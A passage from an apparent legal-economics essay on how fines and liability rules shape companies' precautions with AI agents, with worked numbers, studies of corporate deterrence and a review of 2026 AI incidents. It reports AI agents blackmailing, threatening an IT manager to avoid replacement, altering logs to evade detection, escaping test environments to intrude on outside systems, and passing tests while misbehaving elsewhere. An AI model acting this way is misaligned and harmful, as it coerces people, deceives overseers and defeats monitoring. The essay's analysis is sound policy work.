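On the other hand, software can hold an AI agent's email until someone has read it, which would be impractical for most human employees. Monitoring can then prevent some threats. With a $50 million fine and detection still at 80% for threats that get through, monitoring would pay for itself if it stopped more than four-fifths of threats. The sales manager and a deployer worried about its own records therefore both have a reason to prefer checking emails before they are sent rather than afterwards.

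Arlen and Kraakman also argue that a company's promise to investigate its employees may not be credible, because an investigation costs money and can expose the company to a fine. This matters less for an AI agent that does not fear investigation, but it still matters for the people who supervise the agent. An employee who ignores the agent's alerts may reasonably doubt that the company will look into his mistake if doing so would help a prosecutor.

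### A lower fine for deployers that monitor

A court could instead reward policing through what Arlen and Kraakman call a composite regime. A company faces a high fine by default and a lower one if it monitored properly, investigated and reported what it found. Suppose the fine is $50 million, or $5 million for a deployer that monitors and reports. If the manufacturer monitors, its expected fine is $80,000 (2% × 80% × $5 million), and its total expected cost, including monitoring, is $120,000. Monitoring is now cheaper than doing nothing, which would cost it $200,000.

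The lower fine also has to make reporting worthwhile after a threat has gone out. A manufacturer that finds a threat can report it and pay $5 million, or keep quiet and risk a $50 million fine. Keeping quiet costs less on average only if the chance of discovery is below 10%. Under a flat fine of $10 million, keeping quiet costs less on average unless discovery is certain.

The $5 million fine is slightly too low. Arlen and Kraakman would set the lower fine at the harm divided by the chance of detection under good monitoring, which is $6.25 million here. The manufacturer's expected fine would then equal the expected harm of $100,000, and the manufacturer would still choose monitoring over doing nothing.

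The drawback is that a court must estimate the harm and the chance of detection, and by the time of the trial detection looks inevitable because it has happened. For AI agents, even the chance of a threat is a guess. But Arlen and Kraakman point out that a court can ask whether the company left out some further measure that would have been worth its cost, without working out the ideal amount of monitoring. If the manufacturer could have prevented the harm by adding one cheap email filter, that question would not be very difficult.

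They also prefer partial reductions where companies fear losing the whole reward over one lapse. If the manufacturer lost its entire reduction over one missed alert, it might decide that monitoring was not worth the effort. Separate reductions for monitoring and reporting would preserve some incentive.

### A complete defence for testing

Suppose instead that a deployer that tests its AI agent properly pays no fine. A $10 million fine would not lead it to test, because the test costs $50,000 and the expected fine is only $40,000. A $50 million fine raises the expected fine to $200,000, so the deployer tests.

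After that, the manufacturer has no reason to narrow the permissions, because its expected fine is already zero. If narrower permissions cut the remaining risk by the same proportion as before, they would prevent another $47,500 of expected harm for $30,000, all of which the manufacturer would pay.

The next table shows the manufacturer's total under each rule if it takes only one precaution.

| Rule | None | Testing | Monitoring | Narrower permissions |
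|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat $10 million fine | $40,000 | $60,000 | $200,000 | $32,000 |
| Flat $50 million fine | $200,000 | $100,000 | $840,000 | $40,000 |
| $50 million, or $5 million with monitoring and reporting | $200,000 | $100,000 | $120,000 | $40,000 |
| $50 million, with a complete defence for testing | $200,000 | $50,000 | $840,000 | $40,000 |

Narrower permissions are the cheapest choice in every row and the best single choice for society. The rules matter more when the AI agent needs its access. If losing the old emails cost $60,000 of profit instead of $30,000, narrower permissions would still be best for society, at a cost of $70,000 against $100,000 for testing. The manufacturer would do nothing under the flat $10 million fine, but would narrow the permissions under the flat $50 million fine or the reduced fine for monitoring. Under the testing defence, it would test and leave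 the mailbox connected. The defence leads to this mistake whenever narrowing costs between $40,000 and $90,000.

*Deterring Corporate Crime* (2022) reaches a compatible conclusion about human employees: countries should not exempt a company from liability merely because its compliance programme looks effective. This objection applies especially to a defence based on testing, because an AI agent can pass a test and still misbehave elsewhere. Some Claude models did so after training on situations similar to the tests.

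### How many AI agents to deploy

Even a perfectly designed defence can leave people doing a risky activity too often, a problem the Harvard economist Steven Shavell analysed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Under a negligence rule, an injurer pays only if he failed to take proper care. A careful driver therefore pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, and ignores the risk to pedestrians when he decides how far to drive. Under strict liability he pays for every accident he causes, so he takes care and also drives only when the trip is worth the risk. The same applies to businesses. Under negligence, careful taxi drivers charge too little because their fares don't have to cover accidents, so customers take too many rides.

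For a deployer, the equivalent of driving further is using more AI agents or giving them more negotiations. Suppose an agent earns $80,000 a year before safety costs and cannot work without wide permissions. If testing is a complete defence, the manufacturer spends $50,000 on tests, keeps $30,000 and deploys the agent. But the tested agent still causes $50,000 of expected harm, so society loses $20,000 a year. Under the flat $50 million fine, the manufacturer would pay for that harm, so it would not deploy the agent.

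Strict liability is the right rule here because the people at risk can do little to protect themselves. Shavell shows that when victims' behaviour also affects the risk, no rule based only on the parties' care and the harm gives both sides the right incentives. A supplier could refuse to deal with AI agents, but a sales manager can do little about emails the manufacturer already holds.

Courts usually reserve strict liability in civil cases for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that requiring the activity to be uncommon is a mistake. Without that requirement, deployers could not escape strict liability just because AI purchasing agents had become common. His argument concerns compensation, though, and it does not follow that a careful deployer deserves a criminal conviction.

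### Deployers that cannot pay

All these rules assume that the deployer has enough money to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because he cannot lose more than he has. A start-up with $2 million in assets and the same purchasing agent would face an expected fine of $8,000, whether the nominal fine was $10 million or $50 million. None of the three precautions would be worth buying. A large company could get the same advantage by running its AI agents through a subsidiary with few assets.

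Shavell finds that the problem is less severe under negligence, because proper care removes liability rather than only making it less likely. In the example, a deployer facing a $50 million fine needs about $16.7 million in assets before testing pays if it has no defence, and $12.5 million if testing is a defence. But a later article, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that strict liability leads to more care than negligence when precautions require money rather than effort, so the ranking depends on the model's assumptions.

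Legislators could require deployers to hold minimum assets or buy liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can keep out some businesses that have few assets but ought to operate. Insurance improves precautions if the insurer can observe them and weakens them if it can't. An insurer could check an AI agent's permissions from a list of its accounts, but would find it harder to tell whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts. Insurance suits damages better than criminal fines, since a fine that an insurer pays hardly punishes the deployer.

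Limited liability is only one reason penalties may be too weak. *Profitable Misconduct* (2026) adds that politicians may protect important companies, that large companies can make enforcement too expensive for governments with fewer resources, and that prosecutors struggle to find the responsible individuals when responsibility is spread across a company. Using AI agents spreads that responsibility even further.

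Very large fines may also deter less than their expected value suggests. A $50 million fine with a 20% chance of detection has the same expected value as a $12.5 million fine with an 80% chance, but Arlen and Kraakman cite evidence that individuals respond more to a likely small penalty than to an unlikely large one. In later work described in NYU Law's *Minding the Law*, Arlen and Lewis Kornhauser argue that people also care about others' well-being and their own social standing. A purchasing director might narrow an agent's permissions because she would be ashamed if it blackmailed someone, regardless of the expected fine.

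### What the legal rules reward

Under current respondeat superior doctrine, the purchasing agent's threat is not an employee's crime, so the manufacturer's expected criminal fine is zero. Criminal law gives the manufacturer no financial reason to take any of the three precautions. If a human buyer posed the same risk, the expected fine would be $40,000 a year at the $10 million level, so replacing the buyer with an AI agent saves that amount on top of the salary. Diamantis wants to remove this incentive to automate.

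If courts accepted his employed algorithm, the manufacturer would face something like the flat fine. That would encourage testing and narrower permissions if fines were high enough, but could discourage monitoring. Since 1991, the US Sentencing Guidelines have reduced this problem for convicted companies by lowering fines for those that meet certain compliance duties. Arlen and Kraakman regard the guidelines as a flawed composite regime that gives companies too little reason to monitor, investigate and report.

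A collective knowledge rule can reward a deployer for not testing or monitoring its AI agent. Suppose a company can be fined $50 million, but only if it knew its agent was dangerous. A company that never tests the agent or reads its logs may have no knowledge to add up, in which case its expected fine is zero. A company that tests the agent, finds that it makes threats, fixes most of the problem and keeps using it spends $50,000 on tests and faces another $50,000 in expected fines. The more careful company is $100,000 worse off, and a larger fine would widen the gap.

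Treating a company as knowing everything its employees collectively know removes its incentive to keep them ill-informed, but the company still gains by never collecting the information. Treating wilful blindness as knowledge solves only part of this problem, because it does not cover a director who never thought of testing, whereas a negligence standard would.

Failure-to-prevent offences come closest to the complete defence, and their effect depends on what courts accept as reasonable procedures. If a court accepted extensive test results alone, it would produce the mistake described earlier. If it also asked why the AI agent could read old private emails, it would push the manufacturer to narrow the agent's permissions, which is the cheapest way to prevent most of the harm. The manufacturer would then not need to test the agent as well, because $50,000 of testing could prevent at most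 $10,000 of further expected harm.

That would still leave $10,000 of expected harm a year for each AI agent, which a deployer with a complete defence would ignore when deciding how many to use. Arlen and Kraakman mention a version of their composite regime that addresses this by making the lower payment civil and only the high default penalty criminal. The manufacturer would have to compensate the supplier even if it had been careful, but would be guilty of a crime only if it had been careless. This combination seems the most attractive because it charges deployers for the harm their agents do and condemns only those at fault.

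### Developers and deployers

The developer and the deployer control different precautions, so it matters which of them pays the fine. If only the developer were liable, the manufacturer would have no reason to give up $30,000 of profit by disconnecting the old emails, and the developer might not know the emails existed.

If deployers alone were liable, they would waste money repeating each other's work. A thousand deployers each spending $50,000 a year on testing would spend $50 million a year in total. If the developer could make the model equally safe for $5 million, each deployer would save money by paying the developer a little more for the safer version.

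Deployers would pay more for a safer model only if they could recognise it. Shavell describes the same problem with restaurants that are not liable for food poisoning. Customers who know how clean each restaurant is will pay extra for a clean kitchen. If they know only the average risk, restaurants cannot charge more for better hygiene, so they don't spend money on it. Deployers are in the same position as these customers when they, rather than the developer, would be liable for an AI agent's coercive acts. Published safety tests only partly solve this problem.

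This is an argument for making both liable. If each paid a fine based on the full harm, each would have good reason to take its own precautions, but together they would pay for the harm twice and might abandon some useful AI agents. Splitting the fine avoids that but weakens each side's incentive. In the worked example, half of a $50 million fine would still be enough to justify narrower permissions, which would save the manufacturer $95,000 in expected fines for $30,000 of lost profit. A split would do more to discourage precautions that only just justify their cost.

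### Building the fine into the AI agent

The models discussed so far use the fine to influence only the people who deploy the AI agent. Nerantzi and Sartor propose using it to influence the agent itself. They address "hard AI crimes", in which an AI agent intentionally does something that would be a crime for a human, but no human intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. They think lawyers should ask how to deter the machine instead of whom to blame. Critics of Becker's model object that real people do not calculate as it assumes and have rights that forbid using them as mere means to deter others. Nerantzi and Sartor think neither objection applies to a program built to maximise a score.

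Their main example is a trading agent that can manipulate a market or trade honestly. Honest trading is worth 2 units. Manipulation is worth 10 if undetected and 8 if detected, because detection damages the user's reputation. With a 20% chance of detection, manipulation has an expected value of 9.6, so the agent manipulates. If the agent must also count a penalty of 100 when it is caught, the expected value falls to −10.4 and it trades honestly. Any penalty above 38 would have the same effect on its choice.

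Nerantzi and Sartor also consider an agent that obeys a rule against manipulation. They see advantages in using a penalty instead, because one calculation can handle both civil and criminal law, and because the agent can still break a contract and pay damages when that is more efficient. They would not make the penalty infinite, since a forbidden act is occasionally justified and courts sometimes accuse the innocent. They also suggest a hybrid agent that never commits the gravest crimes and weighs a penalty for the rest.

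For blackmail, a fixed rule looks better than a price. The purchasing agent has no legitimate need to weigh a threat about an affair against a discount, and a price would lead it to threaten the people least likely to report it. Suppose it expects to save $20,000 by bargaining honestly and $100,000 by making a threat. With a $10 million fine and a 20% chance of detection, the expected fine is $2 million, so it will not make the threat. But if it concludes that a particular sales manager is so frightened of exposure that the chance of detection is only 0.5%, the expected fine falls to $50,000, which is less than the extra $80,000 it would save by making the threat. It could also reduce the chance of detection by altering its logs, as OpenAI's agents did during the attack on Hugging Face.

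The proposal also assumes that the AI agent aims to save its user money. An agent that threatens the IT manager to avoid being replaced is already acting against the manufacturer's wishes, so a fine on the manufacturer might not deter it.

The biggest practical difficulty is that language-model agents do not usually choose each email by calculating explicit costs and benefits. A deployer could put the expected fine in the agent's instructions, but the models in the procurement experiments broke rules in their instructions when a deadline was urgent, and they might ignore the fine just as easily. Nerantzi and Sartor acknowledged in 2024 that the kind of agents they describe were still rare and mostly in laboratories.

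Someone must also have a reason to build the penalty in. Nerantzi and Sartor would require deployers to maintain a mechanism for legal compliance where suitable technology exists, using penalties, fixed rules or both. The Max Planck Institute's project proposes criminal liability for deployers that fail to do so, a question Nerantzi and Sartor leave open. Either way, the deployer still has to compare the cost of the mechanism with the expected penalty for leaving it out.

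## Evidence on how companies respond to liability

The economic models assume a deployer estimates its expected fine and takes precautions accordingly. Nobody can yet test this on companies that use AI agents, because no prosecutor is known to have charged such a company over something its agent did without being told to. The nearest evidence comes from research on how companies respond to laws against pollution, fraud, bribery and tax evasion.

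### What deters corporate crime

For *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), Simpson, Rorie and colleagues searched 41 databases and other sources for studies of whether law and enforcement reduce lawbreaking by companies. They found 265 suitable studies, though many did not report enough data to calculate the size of an effect. They averaged the usable results for each intervention, keeping results for companies separate from those for individual managers and geographic areas.

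Of the 25 averages, 16 pointed towards less crime, but only four were statistically significant. The table shows the results for companies from studies that did not follow them over time. A "difference" is the gap in offending between two groups, measured in standard deviations, and a "correlation" runs from −1 to 1. For both, positive numbers mean less offending.

| Intervention | Effects averaged | Average effect | Significant? |
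|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | 5 | Difference of 0.02 | Narrowly not |
| Punishment, such as fines and prosecutions | 5 | Difference of 0.20 | No |
| Punishment | 10 | Correlation of 0.08 | No |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | 8 | Difference of 0.87 | Yes |
| Regulatory policy | 18 | Correlation of −0.06 | No |
| Several interventions together | 6 | Correlation of 0.11 | Yes |

The regulatory results are hard to interpret. A difference of 0.87 is large by social science standards, but the 18 correlations suggest no benefit. Simpson and colleagues left the large effect out of their conclusions and wrote that regulation worked consistently only on individuals. Combined interventions did better, with small but significant effects on both managers and companies. A correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in offending.

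In *What Works?* (2016), Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues reached similar conclusions from 80 effects in 58 studies. They recommended mixing several kinds of enforcement and thought regular inspections might help substantially if regulators also cooperated with the industry or educated it.

The weak results for punishment fit poorly with models that rely entirely on fines, but they don't show that fines fail. The difference of 0.20 has an uncertainty range of −1.10 to 1.50, so punishment could do a lot of good or a lot of harm. Authorities also tend to punish the companies that offend most, which can make punishment look useless in a study that compares companies at one point in time. Companies rarely face criminal penalties, as Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers*, a review of 33 studies that followed companies over time.

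Even these modest effects may be overestimates. Simpson and colleagues found stronger deterrence in studies without experiments or statistical controls, and in studies that used self-reports rather than official records. Nearly half of the effects concerned environmental offences, which may be easier to detect. Inspectors can measure a factory's discharge, but none regularly read the messages that a manufacturer's AI purchasing agent sends to suppliers. If the findings carry over to AI agents at all, they support checking permissions and logs regularly rather than relying on an occasional large fine.

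### The British offences in practice

Britain's failure-to-prevent offences are a closer comparison, because a company has a defence if it proves that it had good procedures. HMRC, the tax authority, commissioned a telephone survey of 1,002 businesses in 2018, about a year after it became an offence to fail to prevent the facilitation of tax evasion. According to HMRC's *Evaluation of corporate behaviour change in response to the corporate criminal offences* (2019), 27% of businesses knew about the change in the law when the interviewer described it. Of the businesses that knew, 20% had altered their operations because of it (about one in twenty of all businesses surveyed), and 64% had no plans to.

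Among businesses with at least 250 employees, 57% had assessed the risk that someone working for them would help others evade tax, compared with 19% of those with fewer than ten. This suggests that small companies may also be less likely to assess the risks of using AI agents. The survey relied on what managers said about their own companies, and it measured procedures, not tax evasion.

The companies that did change did so before any prosecution, so a new offence can evidently persuade some large companies to act before anyone enforces it. HMRC first charged a company under the tax offence in August 2025, almost eight years after the offence came into force, according to Simmons & Simmons' *First prosecution for failure to prevent facilitation of tax evasion* (2025). It is less clear whether companies keep paying for their procedures through years without a case. WilmerHale's *Bribery Act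 2010* (2021) raised the same doubt about the bribery offence, which had produced only two convictions in a decade.

That number understates enforcement of the bribery offence. By early 2025, the Serious Fraud Office had also concluded nine cases through deferred prosecution agreements, in which prosecutors suspend a charge while the company pays a penalty and reforms. These settlements totalled more than £1 billion. The figures are from Global Anticorruption Blog's *The UK's Failure-to-Prevent-Bribery Offense Has Succeeded in Preventing Bribery* (2025), which nonetheless concedes that the effects on corporate practice are hard to quantify.

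Sanseverino's *The Impact of Anti-Corruption Laws* provides the best evidence of a change in actual business. The study compares American companies that did business in Britain, and so came under the Bribery Act, with similar American companies that did not. After Parliament passed the Act, the first group shifted business away from countries with a reputation for corruption. The average shift was equivalent to a company with equal revenues in five countries, one of them Saudi Arabia, cutting its Saudi revenue by about 14%. Sanseverino found no such effect when repeating the test with companies that did business in Germany.

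Avoiding a risky country is a bit like narrowing an AI agent's permissions or using fewer agents. The companies gave up some business to reduce their risk, as the models predict. But Sanseverino measured where companies earned money, not whether they paid bribes, and the results reflect the whole Act, not just the failure-to-prevent offence.

Companies' published reports are a poor guide to their conduct. In *Corporate Disclosures on Curbing Bribery and the UK Bribery Act 2010*, Islam, Haque and colleagues studied the 100 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. The companies wrote much more about preventing bribery after the Act, but their reports did not match the bribery incidents journalists reported. Some of those incidents were only allegations, so a company could have had good reasons for leaving them out. Even so, a court should not give too much weight to a deployer's published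 policy against threats by AI agents. Harris and Campbell (2024) also examined annual reports in *Analysing the impact of the failure to prevent Bribery offence*, and noted that there is little research on how the offence affects corporate behaviour.

### Credit for precautions in the United States

Having good procedures is not a general defence under American federal law, but companies get credit for them when prosecutors decide whether to charge and when judges set the fine.

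Under the US Sentencing Guidelines, a judge starts with a base fine, which depends on the seriousness of the offence and the money involved, and multiplies it according to a culpability score. The score starts at five points. An effective compliance programme takes off three, and a company that promptly reports its own offence, cooperates and accepts responsibility loses five. With a base fine of $10 million and no other adjustments, the results are:

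| What the company did | Score | Range of fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | $10 million to $20 million |
| Effective programme | 2 | $4 million to $8 million |
| Reported itself, cooperated and accepted responsibility | 0 | $0.5 million to $2 million |
| Both | Below 0 | $0.5 million to $2 million |

In this example, a company that reports itself gains nothing more from its programme, because the scale stops at zero. But the programme may have made the report possible. The five points are available only if the company comes forward before a government investigation or an imminent threat of disclosure, and a manufacturer that never reads its purchasing agent's emails cannot report a threat before the supplier does.

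Prosecutors can be more lenient than judges. They can offer deferred prosecution agreements, and in 2025 the Justice Department's Criminal Division promised not to prosecute companies that reported themselves, cooperated fully and fixed the problem, unless there were aggravating circumstances.

Federal prosecutors use a published list of questions to judge a company's compliance programme, and the Justice Department added several about AI in September 2024. Prosecutors now ask whether the company has assessed how AI could affect its ability to obey the law, how it monitors the technology, and what standard of human decision-making it uses to assess the results. They also ask how quickly it can detect and correct AI decisions that conflict with its values. The manufacturer in the purchasing example would have poor answers, since nobody there was checking the agent's emails. But it might never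 have to give them, because the department's guidance of December 2026 makes a charge unlikely when an agent acted without instructions.

It is unclear whether compliance programmes that earn companies leniency prevent crime. The US Sentencing Commission counted 4,946 organisations sentenced between 1992 and 2022, of which only 11 had received the reduction for an effective programme. The number could be so low because companies with good programmes seldom commit crimes, because prosecutors let them off before they reach a judge, or because judges find it hard to call a programme effective when a crime has just happened.

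Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson wrote in *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence* (2020) that relatively little was known about whether ethics training, random audits and hotlines reduce lawbreaking, or whether criminal prosecution works better than civil or regulatory action. A prosecutor can easily check that a deployer has a testing policy and a training course, but it is much harder to show that these measures stopped an AI agent from threatening someone.

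### Who found the incidents of 2026

The AI incidents of 2026 give some idea of how companies look for and report misconduct when they face little pressure from criminal law.

| Incident | Who found it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Article attacking the matplotlib maintainer | The victim | Almost no time, since the agent sent him the link |
| Attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI traced it to its own tests, but the victim had already contacted the FBI | About a week after the agents escaped |
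| First three intrusions by Anthropic's models | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | More than two months for the earliest, from April |
| Fourth intrusion | Anthropic, while preparing files for METR | About seven months |
| False homicide tip | Anthropic | 72 days |

The timing for Hugging Face comes from press reports summarised by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The firm also writes that the affected companies did not identify the activity themselves, which is hard to reconcile with Hugging Face having already called the FBI. That description fits Anthropic's case better, because at least some victims there learned what had happened only when Anthropic told them.

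OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and on 30 July it disclosed three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. An employee who read 1,000 of the runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, so occasional spot checks would probably have found nothing.

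Even this review was incomplete, because the AI agent Anthropic used to search for the relevant transcripts missed a batch. Staff found the missing batch in August while compiling records for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

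Anthropic had the records of the January intrusion, but nobody examined them until outsiders gave the company a reason to. Lowenstein Sandler concludes that logs are not a safeguard if nobody reads them. An ordinary deployer could easily make the same mistake, because software stores an AI agent's messages automatically, but the company has to pay someone to read them.

In October METR published a review of a different claim by Anthropic, that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, it also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic has since tested new monitors that can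 block actions as they happen, and reports that they reliably catch the behaviour seen in the intrusions. That is encouraging, but new kinds of misconduct are harder to catch.

### Would a criminal threat have helped?

One could take these events as evidence that companies will search for incidents and disclose them without any threat of prosecution. No federal criminal investigation was public when Anthropic searched its records, told the victims within days and published what it had found. It later admitted that its first search had missed something and gave METR access to its staff and confidential information. A company afraid of prosecution might have asked its lawyers to keep the search narrow, since monitoring can raise the expected fine by producing evidence. It would have had even less reason to review another 481 million transcripts, as Anthropic did.

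But the companies were under some pressure. OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack quiet once Hugging Face went to the FBI, and Anthropic began its review only after a rival made the problem public. Both companies also had reputations to protect and could expect civil claims. If California's allegations are true, OpenAI also did not disclose most of its incidents.

A criminal threat might also have made the companies review their records sooner if the offence were failing to review them or failing to report what they found. Under such a law, Anthropic might have found the January intrusion in February. But if a company were guilty whenever its records revealed an intrusion, it would have a reason to leave them unread. The reduction for self-reporting in the US guidelines also encourages companies to review their records early, but only if they think a conviction is likely.

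The events of 2026 cannot show which effect would be stronger, because they involve very few companies and include no comparison group that faced a criminal threat. The evidence also omits companies that never searched their records, or that searched and did not disclose what they found. California's lawsuit and the reported European plans to investigate both companies may also change how others behave, because the next company to find an intrusion in its logs will know that publishing it can lead to legal action.

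OpenAI and Anthropic are also unusual deployers. They build the models, employ people who study how models misbehave, and can use their own AI to review millions of transcripts. A manufacturer that rents a purchasing agent has none of these advantages, and its customers do not choose it for its record on AI safety. The only ordinary deployer in these cases, the operator of the agent MJ Rathbun, left it running after the attack.
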